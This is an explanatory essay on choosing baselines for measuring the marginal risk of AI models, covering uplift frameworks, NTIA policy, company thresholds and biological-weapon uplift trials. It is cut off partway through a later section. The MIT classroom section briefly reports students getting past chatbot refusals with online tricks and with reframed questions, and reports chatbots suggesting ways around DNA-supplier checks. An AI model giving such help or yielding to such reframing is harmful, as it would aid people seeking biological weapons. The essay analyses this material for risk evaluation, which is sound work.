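# Choosing what to compare against in studies of AI risk

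## What marginal risk means and why regulators ask "compared to what"

Governments, universities and AI companies run studies to find out whether an AI model makes serious harms more likely, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a computer break-in, a fraud, or a faked sexual image of a real person. Most of these harms are older than the models, and people can pursue them with other tools. Recording what someone did with a model's help therefore doesn't show how much the model added. To measure that, researchers compare the result with a baseline, such as what people can do with an ordinary search engine, with an AI model they already have, or with years of professional training. The same result can look alarming against one baseline and trivial against another, so the choice of baseline can determine a study's conclusion.

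### The basic terms

Safety engineers commonly describe a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Absolute risk* is the total chance and size of a harm, from all causes together. *Marginal risk* is the difference in risk between a world with a given model (or a given release of it) and a stated *baseline*, the state of the world from which one counts the increase:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk under the baseline

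"Marginal" has its economic sense here, the extra amount. It does not mean "small".

A study cannot reproduce the whole baseline, so it uses a *comparator*, the concrete group, tool or model that represents it. If the baseline is a world in which people have the internet but no chatbot, the comparator might be forty students with a web browser. In a trial, the participants who get the comparator instead of the model under test form the *control arm*. *Uplift* is how much access to the model improves what people can do, and researchers estimate it from the difference in results between the control arm and the participants who get the model. Uplift is not quite the same as marginal risk, because people might learn a great deal about a weapon from a model that adds little danger if they still cannot buy a material they need.

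Analysts often begin with the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a scenario with no language model and estimates each step from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review. It then estimates what the use of language models adds to the risk. The method fits badly where the harm is an AI system escaping human control, because that scenario has no version without AI to use as a baseline.

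Marginal risk can also be negative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example from scoring bids for a contract. Across 200 synthetic cases, an AI system paired with a human evaluator gave inconsistent decisions slightly less often than two humans did, a difference of −0.2%. With so few cases, it is safer to read this result as "no worse" than as "better". People use the same subtraction when they assess the marginal risk of AI for weapons.

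### An invented example

In an invented example, 4% of novices succeed at a harmful task with web search alone, 9% with an existing open-weight model, and 10% with a new model. Experts working without AI succeed 40% of the time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall it.

| Comparator | Success with the comparator | New model's 10% divided by it | New model's 10% minus it |
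|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | 2.5 | +6 percentage points |
| Existing open-weight model | 9% | 1.1 | +1 percentage point |
| Expert | 40% | 0.25 | −30 percentage points |

The new model makes a novice 2.5 times as dangerous as web search does, but only 1.1 times as dangerous as the open-weight model does, an increase few people would find notable. A novice with the new model is a quarter as capable as the expert. These results differ only because the baseline changes, since the model and the 10% figure are the same in every row.

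The comparison with the expert shows how far novices using the new model still fall short of real skill. This is useful to know, but unlike the other comparisons, it doesn't measure marginal risk as the formula defines it, because taking the model away would not turn novices into experts. The minus 30 points therefore don't mean that the model reduces danger.

The last two columns can also give different impressions of the same result. Dividing one rate by the other gives a *risk ratio*, and subtracting gives a *risk difference*. If the task were a thousand times harder, so that 0.004% of novices succeeded with web search and 0.01% with the new model, the ratio would still be 2.5, and a headline could still call the model "two and a half times as dangerous". But the difference would shrink from 60 extra successes per thousand attempts to 6 per hundred thousand. The ratio can also make an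 increase look small. A rise from 40% to 46% adds the same six points as the rise from 4% to 10%, but the ratio is only 1.15.

Heart attacks kill far more people than sharks do, so a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks causes many more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives this example to support its recommendation that, where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, companies and regulators set their limits on the increase in risk and state that increase in absolute terms, as a risk difference.

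Expected harm depends on how many people try, what share of them succeed and how much damage each success does, so the difference in success rates is only part of it. If a thousand people attempt the invented task, the new model leads to 60 more successes than web search. If nobody attempts it, the model adds no harm, even with a success rate 2.5 times as high. A model could also lead more people to try, for instance by making the task look easy, and a trial that gives every participant the same assignment cannot measure that effect.

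### Why a rule needs a comparison

A regulator who reads "10%" does not yet know what a rule would achieve. Suppose the government forbids the release of the new model. The novices still have the open-weight model on their hard disks, so they use that instead of going back to web search. The ban lowers their chance of success from 10% to 9%. If nobody had released the open-weight model, the same ban would have lowered it from 10% to 4%, six times as much.

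A ban also takes the model away from everyone who would have used it for something harmless. Regulators have to weigh that loss against the harm the ban prevents, which is one point or six points but never the full ten. The comparison also helps regulators avoid unfairly restricting one technology while leaving alone another that poses the same danger.

The regulator must also be able to trace the harm to the thing being regulated. *Propaganda or Science*, a polemical forum post from late 2023 about AI and bioterrorism, divides this requirement into two principles. Its "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, since there is no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder when an encyclopedia does so. Its "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing information is what holds attackers back. The post uses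 the analogy of the atomic bomb, for which refined uranium is scarce, so governments can control the uranium and leave the physics textbooks alone. If getting information were only a thousandth of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove at most that thousandth.

Some safety rules set fixed limits on risk, while others compare a new system with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists fixed limits from older industries. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. European transport regulation has a comparative rule, known as GAMAB from the French for "globally at least as good", under which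 a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI policy adopted the comparative approach early, during a debate about open-weight models and pathogens.

### A classroom exercise without a control arm

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Dual-use" knowledge serves both legitimate research and harm. Students without a scientific background and their instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one hour and one computer with several chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. They had to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

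Within the hour the chatbots had named four candidate viruses, outlined how laboratories make viruses from synthetic DNA, and suggested ways around the students' lack of skill and the checks that some DNA suppliers make. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online. The third phrased its questions as worries about laboratory leaks and met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that as soon as someone credibly identifies pandemic-class agents, language models will make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

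No group worked with a search engine alone. In the invented example, this is like having the 10% with nothing to subtract from it. The marginal risk could be the full ten points if no novices succeed without a chatbot, zero if an hour of web searching would have helped them just as much, or negative if the chatbots misled people in ways a textbook would not have. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so ordinary search may have contributed to the results they reported. And because the paper relies on what each group told the class at the end, it has no success rate that a later team could compare with its own control group.

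The paper's only comparison is with experts. According to the paper, the chatbots suggested the laboratory protocols that an expert would identify. This is evidence that the answers were good, but it doesn't show whether the students could have found them without the chatbots.

Soice and colleagues described their work as a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments, and published it because the results worried them. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet lead non-experts through the process of reliably causing a pandemic. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, said that whether current language models were better than search engines at teaching such topics "remains an open question". It argued only that they had the potential to be better, because they can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a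 beginner and point out things that the user did not know to ask about.

Policy documents cited the MIT exercise without this caution. *Propaganda or Science* checked the biological citations in a prominent policy paper on open-weight models and traced much of the evidence to the exercise, which several other policy documents also cited. The post's author ran a handful of Google searches and judged most of the alarming material easy to find, but one person's impression is no substitute for the control arm the exercise lacked. Readers who replied to the post made a better objection, that the policy paper was concerned with future models and expressly did not claim that existing ones were already too risky. That concern is a reasonable ground for precaution, but it is a forecast, and an exercise with 2023 chatbots and no control arm does little to support it.

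### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published the most influential response, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, in February 2024. They asked what additional risk open-weight foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) pose to society compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or another relevant reference point. The paper followed several disputes over releasing models. OpenAI had released its GPT-2 models in stages during 2019 because it feared mass disinformation. In March 2023, the parameters of Meta's LLaMA, which were meant for researchers, leaked within weeks of the model's release, and two US senators responded with a letter of concern. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. That is a reason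 to look closely at how they applied their test, although the test itself applies equally to defenders and critics of open models.

The six-step framework adapts threat modelling, a routine practice in computer security in which analysts write down who might attack, how, and against what defences. One of the paper's cases, the use of language models to write "spear-phishing" emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient), shows what each step requires.

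1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the way it would happen, and the attackers and their resources. Here, low-skilled fraudsters hand the writing to a model.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* People fall for such emails already. How often, and at what cost to society?
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Email services and operating systems filter suspicious messages whether a human or a machine wrote them.
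4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* Given that risk and those defences, does the open model add anything? A persuasive email adds little if the filter stops it. The comparison may also be with a closed model, whose own protections the analyst then has to examine and not take on trust.
5. *Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk.* Defences change in response to attacks, and AI may help the defenders too.
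6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions*, such as whether filters will keep working or whether writing the emails was ever the expensive part.

Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. The spear-phishing study identified its threat clearly and partly covered existing risk and ease of defence, but it did not adequately address existing defences, marginal risk or assumptions. The study of biological misuse, a follow-up to the MIT exercise by an overlapping team, also identified its threat clearly, but it made no comparison with information already on the internet and did not test how well closed models' protections hold up. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material was complete, and most of the seven did not clearly assess marginal risk.

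Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete analysis is insufficient on its own to demonstrate an increase in risk, but is not necessarily flawed. They also had not required that the seven studies set out to measure marginal risk. A blank under step 4 means that nobody had measured that risk, which may still be large. Some researchers were just beginning to measure it directly. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, and randomly assigned some of each group to a control arm, with the internet as the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as one of two new studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack.

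Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two further cases and reached opposite conclusions, which is some evidence that it does not always favour open models. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. They made this judgment in early 2024, and said it depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on improved models not dramatically shifting the balance between attack and defence. They found a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people. People had made such images for years with Photoshop and cruder face-swapping programs, but they could now adapt an open image model to a specific person, run it on a phone and ignore any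 restrictions its developer had built in. The harm was already happening, and plausible defences seemed hard to find.

Kapoor and colleagues also state the framework's limits. It does not weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. They advised governments to fund independent research first and to consider intervening once it had shown a marginal risk large enough to warrant concern, which puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Interventions could include strengthening the systems that attackers would target.

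### The NTIA report

The idea reached the US government within months. In October 2023 President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that called for a report on powerful models whose parameters, or "weights", are widely available. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, but the report had already been published. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published the report that July as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

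Under the report's definition, a marginal risk or benefit is whatever "widely available model weights introduce" on top of the risks and benefits "that come from non-open foundation models or from other technologies more generally". Benefits get the same treatment as risks, which Kapoor and colleagues' framework had left out. NTIA then attached conditions, and a risk had to meet all of them to count as marginal:

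- It must differ in size between models with widely available weights and comparable models without them.
- It must be greater than the risk from non-AI technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the executive order.
- It must come from future open models, over and above those whose weights are already out.

Because a risk has to exceed every comparator on the list, only the smallest gap counts. In the invented example, the new model adds six points over web search but only one over the open-weight model already in circulation, so at most one point would count. A closed version of the new model might shrink the gap further, but the example has no figure for one. NTIA included the last condition because nobody can "un-release" weights, which means restrictions work best on models that are not yet public.

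NTIA wrote that marginal risk does not justify releasing an unsafe open model merely because "other equally unsafe systems already exist". It used marginal risk to avoid rules that would be unduly stricter for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits, and held that the risks of both open and closed models need managing.

The public comments had mostly favoured this approach. A note in NTIA's *Background* chapter quotes Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, among others, in support of weighing marginal risk. Some commenters also drew a policy conclusion. GitHub, for example, wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

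NTIA's own conclusion was more guarded. The evidence, it found, was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons it wrote that no model then current, open or closed, offered uplift over what people could find on the internet, a statement about the models of mid-2024 and no later ones. It recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and build up the capacity, which by its own account the government lacked, to do three things:

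- *Collect evidence*, through research, through audits of the leading closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open models months or years later, and through a list of specific risks, each with warning signs and a threshold for considering action.
- *Evaluate it*, partly by tracking what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it.
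- *Act on it* where marginal risks substantially outweigh marginal benefits. The possible measures ran from allowing public access only through a developer's own servers to a complete bar on distribution. Because restrictions of this kind would burden everyone who works with open models, NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any of them.

The report also identifies a difficulty in its own approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already out, and they can infer relatively little from those about the next release. Evidence strong enough to justify withholding a model's weights might therefore emerge only after the weights are public. NTIA's partial answer was to audit closed models, which helps only if a government has enough time to act on what it learns.

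*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommended that policymakers centre their reasoning on marginal risk, and asked whether foundation models present risks beyond those that society has grown used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reported that many organisations working on the most capable models increasingly relied on the concept, but did not agree on the baseline. Some developers compared a new model with human performance, while others used an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or the models their competitors had on the market.

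## The case for comparing with a world without AI

In 2023, web search was the obvious comparator because most people would have used it if they had no chatbot. Three years later, researchers have to justify that choice. A *pre-AI baseline* consists of the tools available at a fixed date before capable AI models, such as 2021. The best argument for using one starts from the fact that models improve in small steps.

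Suppose the new model in the invented example was the fourth in its line. Novices succeeded 4% of the time with web search, 6% with the first model, 8% with the second, 9% with the third and 10% with the fourth. An analyst who compares each model only with its predecessor reports increases of two, two, one and one percentage points, and a company might reasonably release each model after seeing its result. But novices are now six points more likely to succeed than they were with web search, and none of the four reports shows that total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls this pattern *risk creep* in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, its survey of company policies.

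A fixed baseline also lets researchers compare results from different years. If the baseline moves and measured uplift falls from 2.5-fold one year to 1.1-fold the next, the new model may be safer, or other available models may have become more dangerous. A company can announce a fixed baseline in advance and keep to it whatever its competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that with a moving baseline, a single irresponsible release shifts the standard for everybody.

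### The dates in company thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a date of this kind into their capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, meaning help beyond what they would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

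OpenAI uses the same year to decide which dangers the framework should cover. Among other conditions, a danger has to be "net new", meaning that the same attackers could not cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools "(e.g., available as of 2021)". OpenAI took its conditions partly from Meta, which also has a "net new" test. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's description of Meta's policy, Meta counts other companies' frontier models among the existing tools. The two tests could therefore give opposite answers for the same model.

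Only part of OpenAI's framework uses 2021 as the baseline. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024, and the cybersecurity thresholds have no baseline date.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a later date. Anthropic committed to comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to a model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and said it chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. The two years between the companies' dates matter because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the online resources of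 2023 arguably include a capable chatbot, while those of 2021 do not.

OpenAI has kept its 2021 baseline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses that baseline in its threshold for novices. OpenAI also states there that its older framework remains in use, and it applied the older framework later in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities.

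Anthropic has moved the 2023 date in its policy to a different threshold. In February 2026 it published what it calls a comprehensive rewrite of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). By April, in version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), neither of the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons had a date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, uses 2023 again, this time in the threshold for *novel* weapons. A model crosses that threshold when a well-funded team could use it in place of world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. That wording settles the ambiguity, because it plainly includes GPT-4 in the baseline.

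The threshold for people with basic technical training no longer has a stated baseline. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" such people produce a known type of weapon, but Anthropic does not say compared with what. Uplift trials usually recruit people with this level of training, so Anthropic has removed the baseline date from the threshold that the trials can best inform.

### Written plans and computer tasks

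A trial cannot give its control group the internet as it was in 2021. The nearest practical substitute is the current internet with the AI removed, so researchers use that.

RAND, a US research organisation, ran one of the first such trials, with models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 teams playing the part of attackers to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier work before presenting Amazon's own uplift study, reports that RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. OpenAI's early-2024 study of biologists and students, which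 also had an internet-only control arm, found no significant increase either. These results are dated, since they concern models that are three years old. A trial with 15 teams would also have missed anything but a very large effect.

Anthropic found a large effect in a 2025 trial that gave participants up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reported 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.

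*Claude 4*, a set of published notes on the release, lists the scores behind the larger figure as 25% (± 13) for the control group and 63% (± 13) for the group with Opus 4. Anthropic had set 2.8-fold as the limit of acceptable risk, judged 2.53 "sufficiently close" to it, and released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards that its policy reserved for dangerous models. That was sensible, because a study with groups this small cannot distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the true scores were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or higher than 6.

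The figure is also a ratio of scores for written plans, so it does not mean that someone with Opus 4 is 2.53 times as likely to end up with a weapon. Even a perfect model could show only fourfold uplift, because the control group scored 25% and no plan can score above 100%.

A fixed comparator does not make two results comparable if the task has changed. *RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of what Anthropic published about its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, includes a later virology trial in which the control group averaged 0.27 and participants who used the new model as an agent averaged 0.68, again about a 2.5-fold difference. It doesn't follow that Mythos Preview helps novices exactly as much as Opus 4 did, because the two ratios come from different tests.

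*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports the largest effect so far. Novices worked through eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Nearly nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

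Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than the novices who were using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full benefit. This loses some accuracy on problems with a right answer, and the loss could be much greater in a laboratory, where users have to carry out the advice by hand.

### Choosing a task that controls will fail

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

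With groups of five, chance could easily explain that gap, and experts helped anyone who got stuck. The paper's totals for second attempts do not add up, so only the first attempt is worth quoting. The trial is more useful for showing a problem with the choice of task, which most of the volunteers could complete without AI, given some help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that few or none of the controls in a good uplift trial should be able to finish, because a trial in which most of them succeed cannot detect uplift even if it exists.

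Their second conclusion is harder to accept. They argued that people vary so much in aptitude and motivation that formal tests of statistical significance make no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should aim for rich descriptions of how people use the models. Such descriptions are valuable, but a policy with a numerical limit such as 2.8-fold can't be applied without a numerical estimate. The organisation Active Site had by then run a trial fifteen times as large to get one.

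### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind. From late June to late August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or other instruction in using the equipment, and they chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to the control arm and 77 to the arm with AI, and the staff who assessed the results did not know whose samples they were handling.

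The control arm used the internet as it was in summer 2025, but without AI. Participants could use search engines, Wikipedia, YouTube, online textbooks, public databases and preprints. They could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask for outside help. Firewalls on the network and on the study's laptops and phones blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. Participants could use these devices only during sessions. The rules also forbade them to study the tasks or get help from AI at home, but the firewalls could not enforce this. In exit surveys, four of the 76 participants reported using AI occasionally, in at most a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

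The other arm had everything the controls had, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous exchanges. Its participants could switch between models and got new ones, such as GPT-5, as the companies released them. All 153 participants in the study took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which arm they were in.

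The preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed them. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI, or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. With so few successes, two more among the people with AI would have put them ahead.

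So few people finished because the tasks were much harder than anyone had expected. The researchers had chosen the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI arm would finish. Subject experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the controls' actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The task at Los Alamos had been too easy for the controls, while these tasks were too hard for nearly everyone. A trial is equally uninformative about uplift whether both arms fail or both succeed.

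Most of the trial's other evidence, though, favored the AI arm, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059), and the people with AI succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

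Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that access to AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the main one had proved too weak, so it deserves less trust than one they had planned in advance. Still, the most likely interpretation of the whole trial is that AI gives a modest benefit. The 5.2% and 6.6% are based on only nine successes, which are far too few to prove that AI does not help novices in the laboratory.

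Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. As the weeks passed, the people with AI came to think less of its help, while the controls grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells. Four in ten people in the AI arm never showed a model a picture of their work, though that seems an obvious step for a beginner who cannot tell whether cells look healthy.

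Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they had no tools built on top of the models. The Frontier Model Forum, the same industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

### Where the models themselves went wrong

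Some readers took the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire only by doing. If that were the whole explanation, better chatbots would not change the result much. In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, after going back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

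They concentrated on one of the core tasks, which begins with a decision that needs no manual skill: which of the supplied materials to use, and by which method. A model can work this out on a computer. The notebooks showed that, of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, 27 used a wrong combination in their final attempt and another four chose a wrong method. Only the remaining 29 reached the hands-on stage with any chance of success, and 12 of them (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had implied a success rate of 21%, which suggested that most people failed at the hands-on work. It counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had asked for several materials, with the right ones somewhere among them.

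Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models handled badly worded questions much worse than 2026 models do, and made consequential mistakes that the newer models no longer make. As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable. The researchers note that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway.

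The reanalysis explains why the AI arm did badly, but it does not show that 2026 models would put that arm ahead of the controls. The recount covers only people who had AI, and better advice in a transcript may not lead to better results at the bench. Finding out would require running the trial again. If the tasks stayed the same, the 2025 control arm could still serve as a reference, which is the practical value of a fixed baseline. A new trial that gave its controls 2025 chatbots would measure something different, and its results could not be compared with the old ones in the same way.

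### Why trials with the same control arm disagree

All of these trials compare AI with the internet alone, and their results run from no detectable effect to more than fourfold.

| Trial | Models | What participants produced | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Summer 2023 | Written attack plans | – | – | No significant difference |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Written acquisition plans, up to 2 days | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
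| Los Alamos pilot | OpenAI o1 | Laboratory work over 3 days, first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Active Site, core tasks | Mid-2025, several | Laboratory work over 8 weeks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Active Site, typical task | Mid-2025, several | Pooled estimate from all five tasks | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang | Several | Answers to computer-based problems, up to 13 hours | – | – | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

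The results differ partly because the studies tested models from different dates. RAND and Anthropic both asked for written plans, but the models they tested were about two years apart. Both trials were small, so some of the difference between their results may also be due to chance.

A difference in models cannot explain the gap between the Anthropic and Active Site results, because the Active Site participants had access to Opus 4 and its strongest competitors. The studies differed most in what participants had to produce. A language model can write most of a plan for its user, and a grader then marks the text. But it cannot do laboratory work itself. It can only help through a beginner, who may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The same applies to the even larger gap between Active Site and Zhang's computer-based problems.

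Scoring also affects the results. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, while Active Site's main outcome was all or nothing across three difficult tasks. When Hong and colleagues counted intermediate steps instead, the advantage of AI became visible. The length of the study may also matter, though no trial has tested this. A patient novice might catch up over eight weeks with YouTube but has little time to learn a new field in two days with a search engine.

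The disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Anthropic's 2.53 lies just inside Active Site's interval for a typical task, which ends at 2.62, and Zhang's interval begins at 2.63. All of the evidence in the table would fit if AI multiplied the quality of novices' plans by two and a half and their success in the laboratory by one and a half. For a company deciding on safeguards, the written-plan trials work better as an early warning, and the laboratory trials as a check on whether the danger has become practical. If a threshold specifies the baseline but not the task, the company can choose whichever kind of trial gives the more convenient result.

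### The objection that nobody lives in 2021

Attackers in late 2026 already have chatbots, so a 2.53-fold increase over web search greatly overstates what a company could prevent by holding back one release, as with the ban in the invented example. On this view, a pre-AI baseline is out of date, and a study that uses it measures an effect nobody can act on.

Defenders of a fixed baseline usually reply that it need not describe the present. Climate scientists measure global warming from the late nineteenth century. No policy could bring that climate back next year, yet the figure of 1.5 degrees is meaningful, and it would be much less so if each decade's warming were measured only from the decade before. The reply holds when the question is how much AI has added to the danger altogether, which a society needs to know to decide how much to spend on defences such as vaccines and the screening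 of orders for synthetic DNA. But a comparison with a world without AI doesn't show how much a company's next release will add, and defenders of the fixed baseline should not claim that it does.

A dated baseline differs from a baseline without AI because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, threats also change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. If OpenAI's 2021 baseline is read literally, every improvement in instructional videos since that year counts as uplift from AI. The control group in the Active Site trial had the videos of 2025, which both arms found more useful than any language model, so it may well have done better than a group with only the tools of 2021. If so, the trial understates uplift as OpenAI defines it. It still measures AI's contribution better, because both arms had the same videos and only one had the AI. Anthropic's 2025 trial may instead overstate uplift against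 Anthropic's own baseline, because its control group had only basic internet resources, although "2023-level online resources" might have included GPT-4. This makes hardly any difference if RAND was right that the models of 2023 added little to attack planning, but RAND's finding rests on 15 teams.

Companies also have a commercial reason to dislike a fixed date, since it can hold them back while competitors with weaker safeguards carry on. At least one company has given a different reason for an internet-only control arm than keeping the baseline fixed. Anthropic, in its account of the planning trials, wrote that the usefulness of AI should be measured against "the most easily accessible alternative", which it took to be the internet. This argument depends on what people would use instead, so it no longer supports an internet-only control arm once a free chatbot is easier to reach than good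 search results.

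## The case for comparing with AI models already available

In late 2026, someone whose request is refused by one chatbot can usually try another. A *post-AI baseline* accounts for this by including the AI models already available, so it changes as they improve. The argument for using one is that a company deciding whether to release a model, or how closely to guard it, cannot recall the models that others have published and can affect only what its own model adds to them.

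In the invented example, a ban on the new model lowered novices' success only from 10% to 9%, because they still had the open-weight model. Even perfect filters on the new model would prevent only one success per hundred novices, since a novice they stop can turn to the same open-weight model. Building filters takes engineering work from the company, and a filter hinders legitimate biologists whenever it mistakes their questions for an attacker's.

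The same reasoning supports strict safeguards on a model that is far ahead of the rest. If 30% of novices succeeded with the new model, the filters would prevent 21 successes per hundred novices even with the open-weight model available, and 26 without it. The choice of baseline therefore matters most for companies that are catching up, whose new models resemble models people can already get.

### Two kinds of baseline

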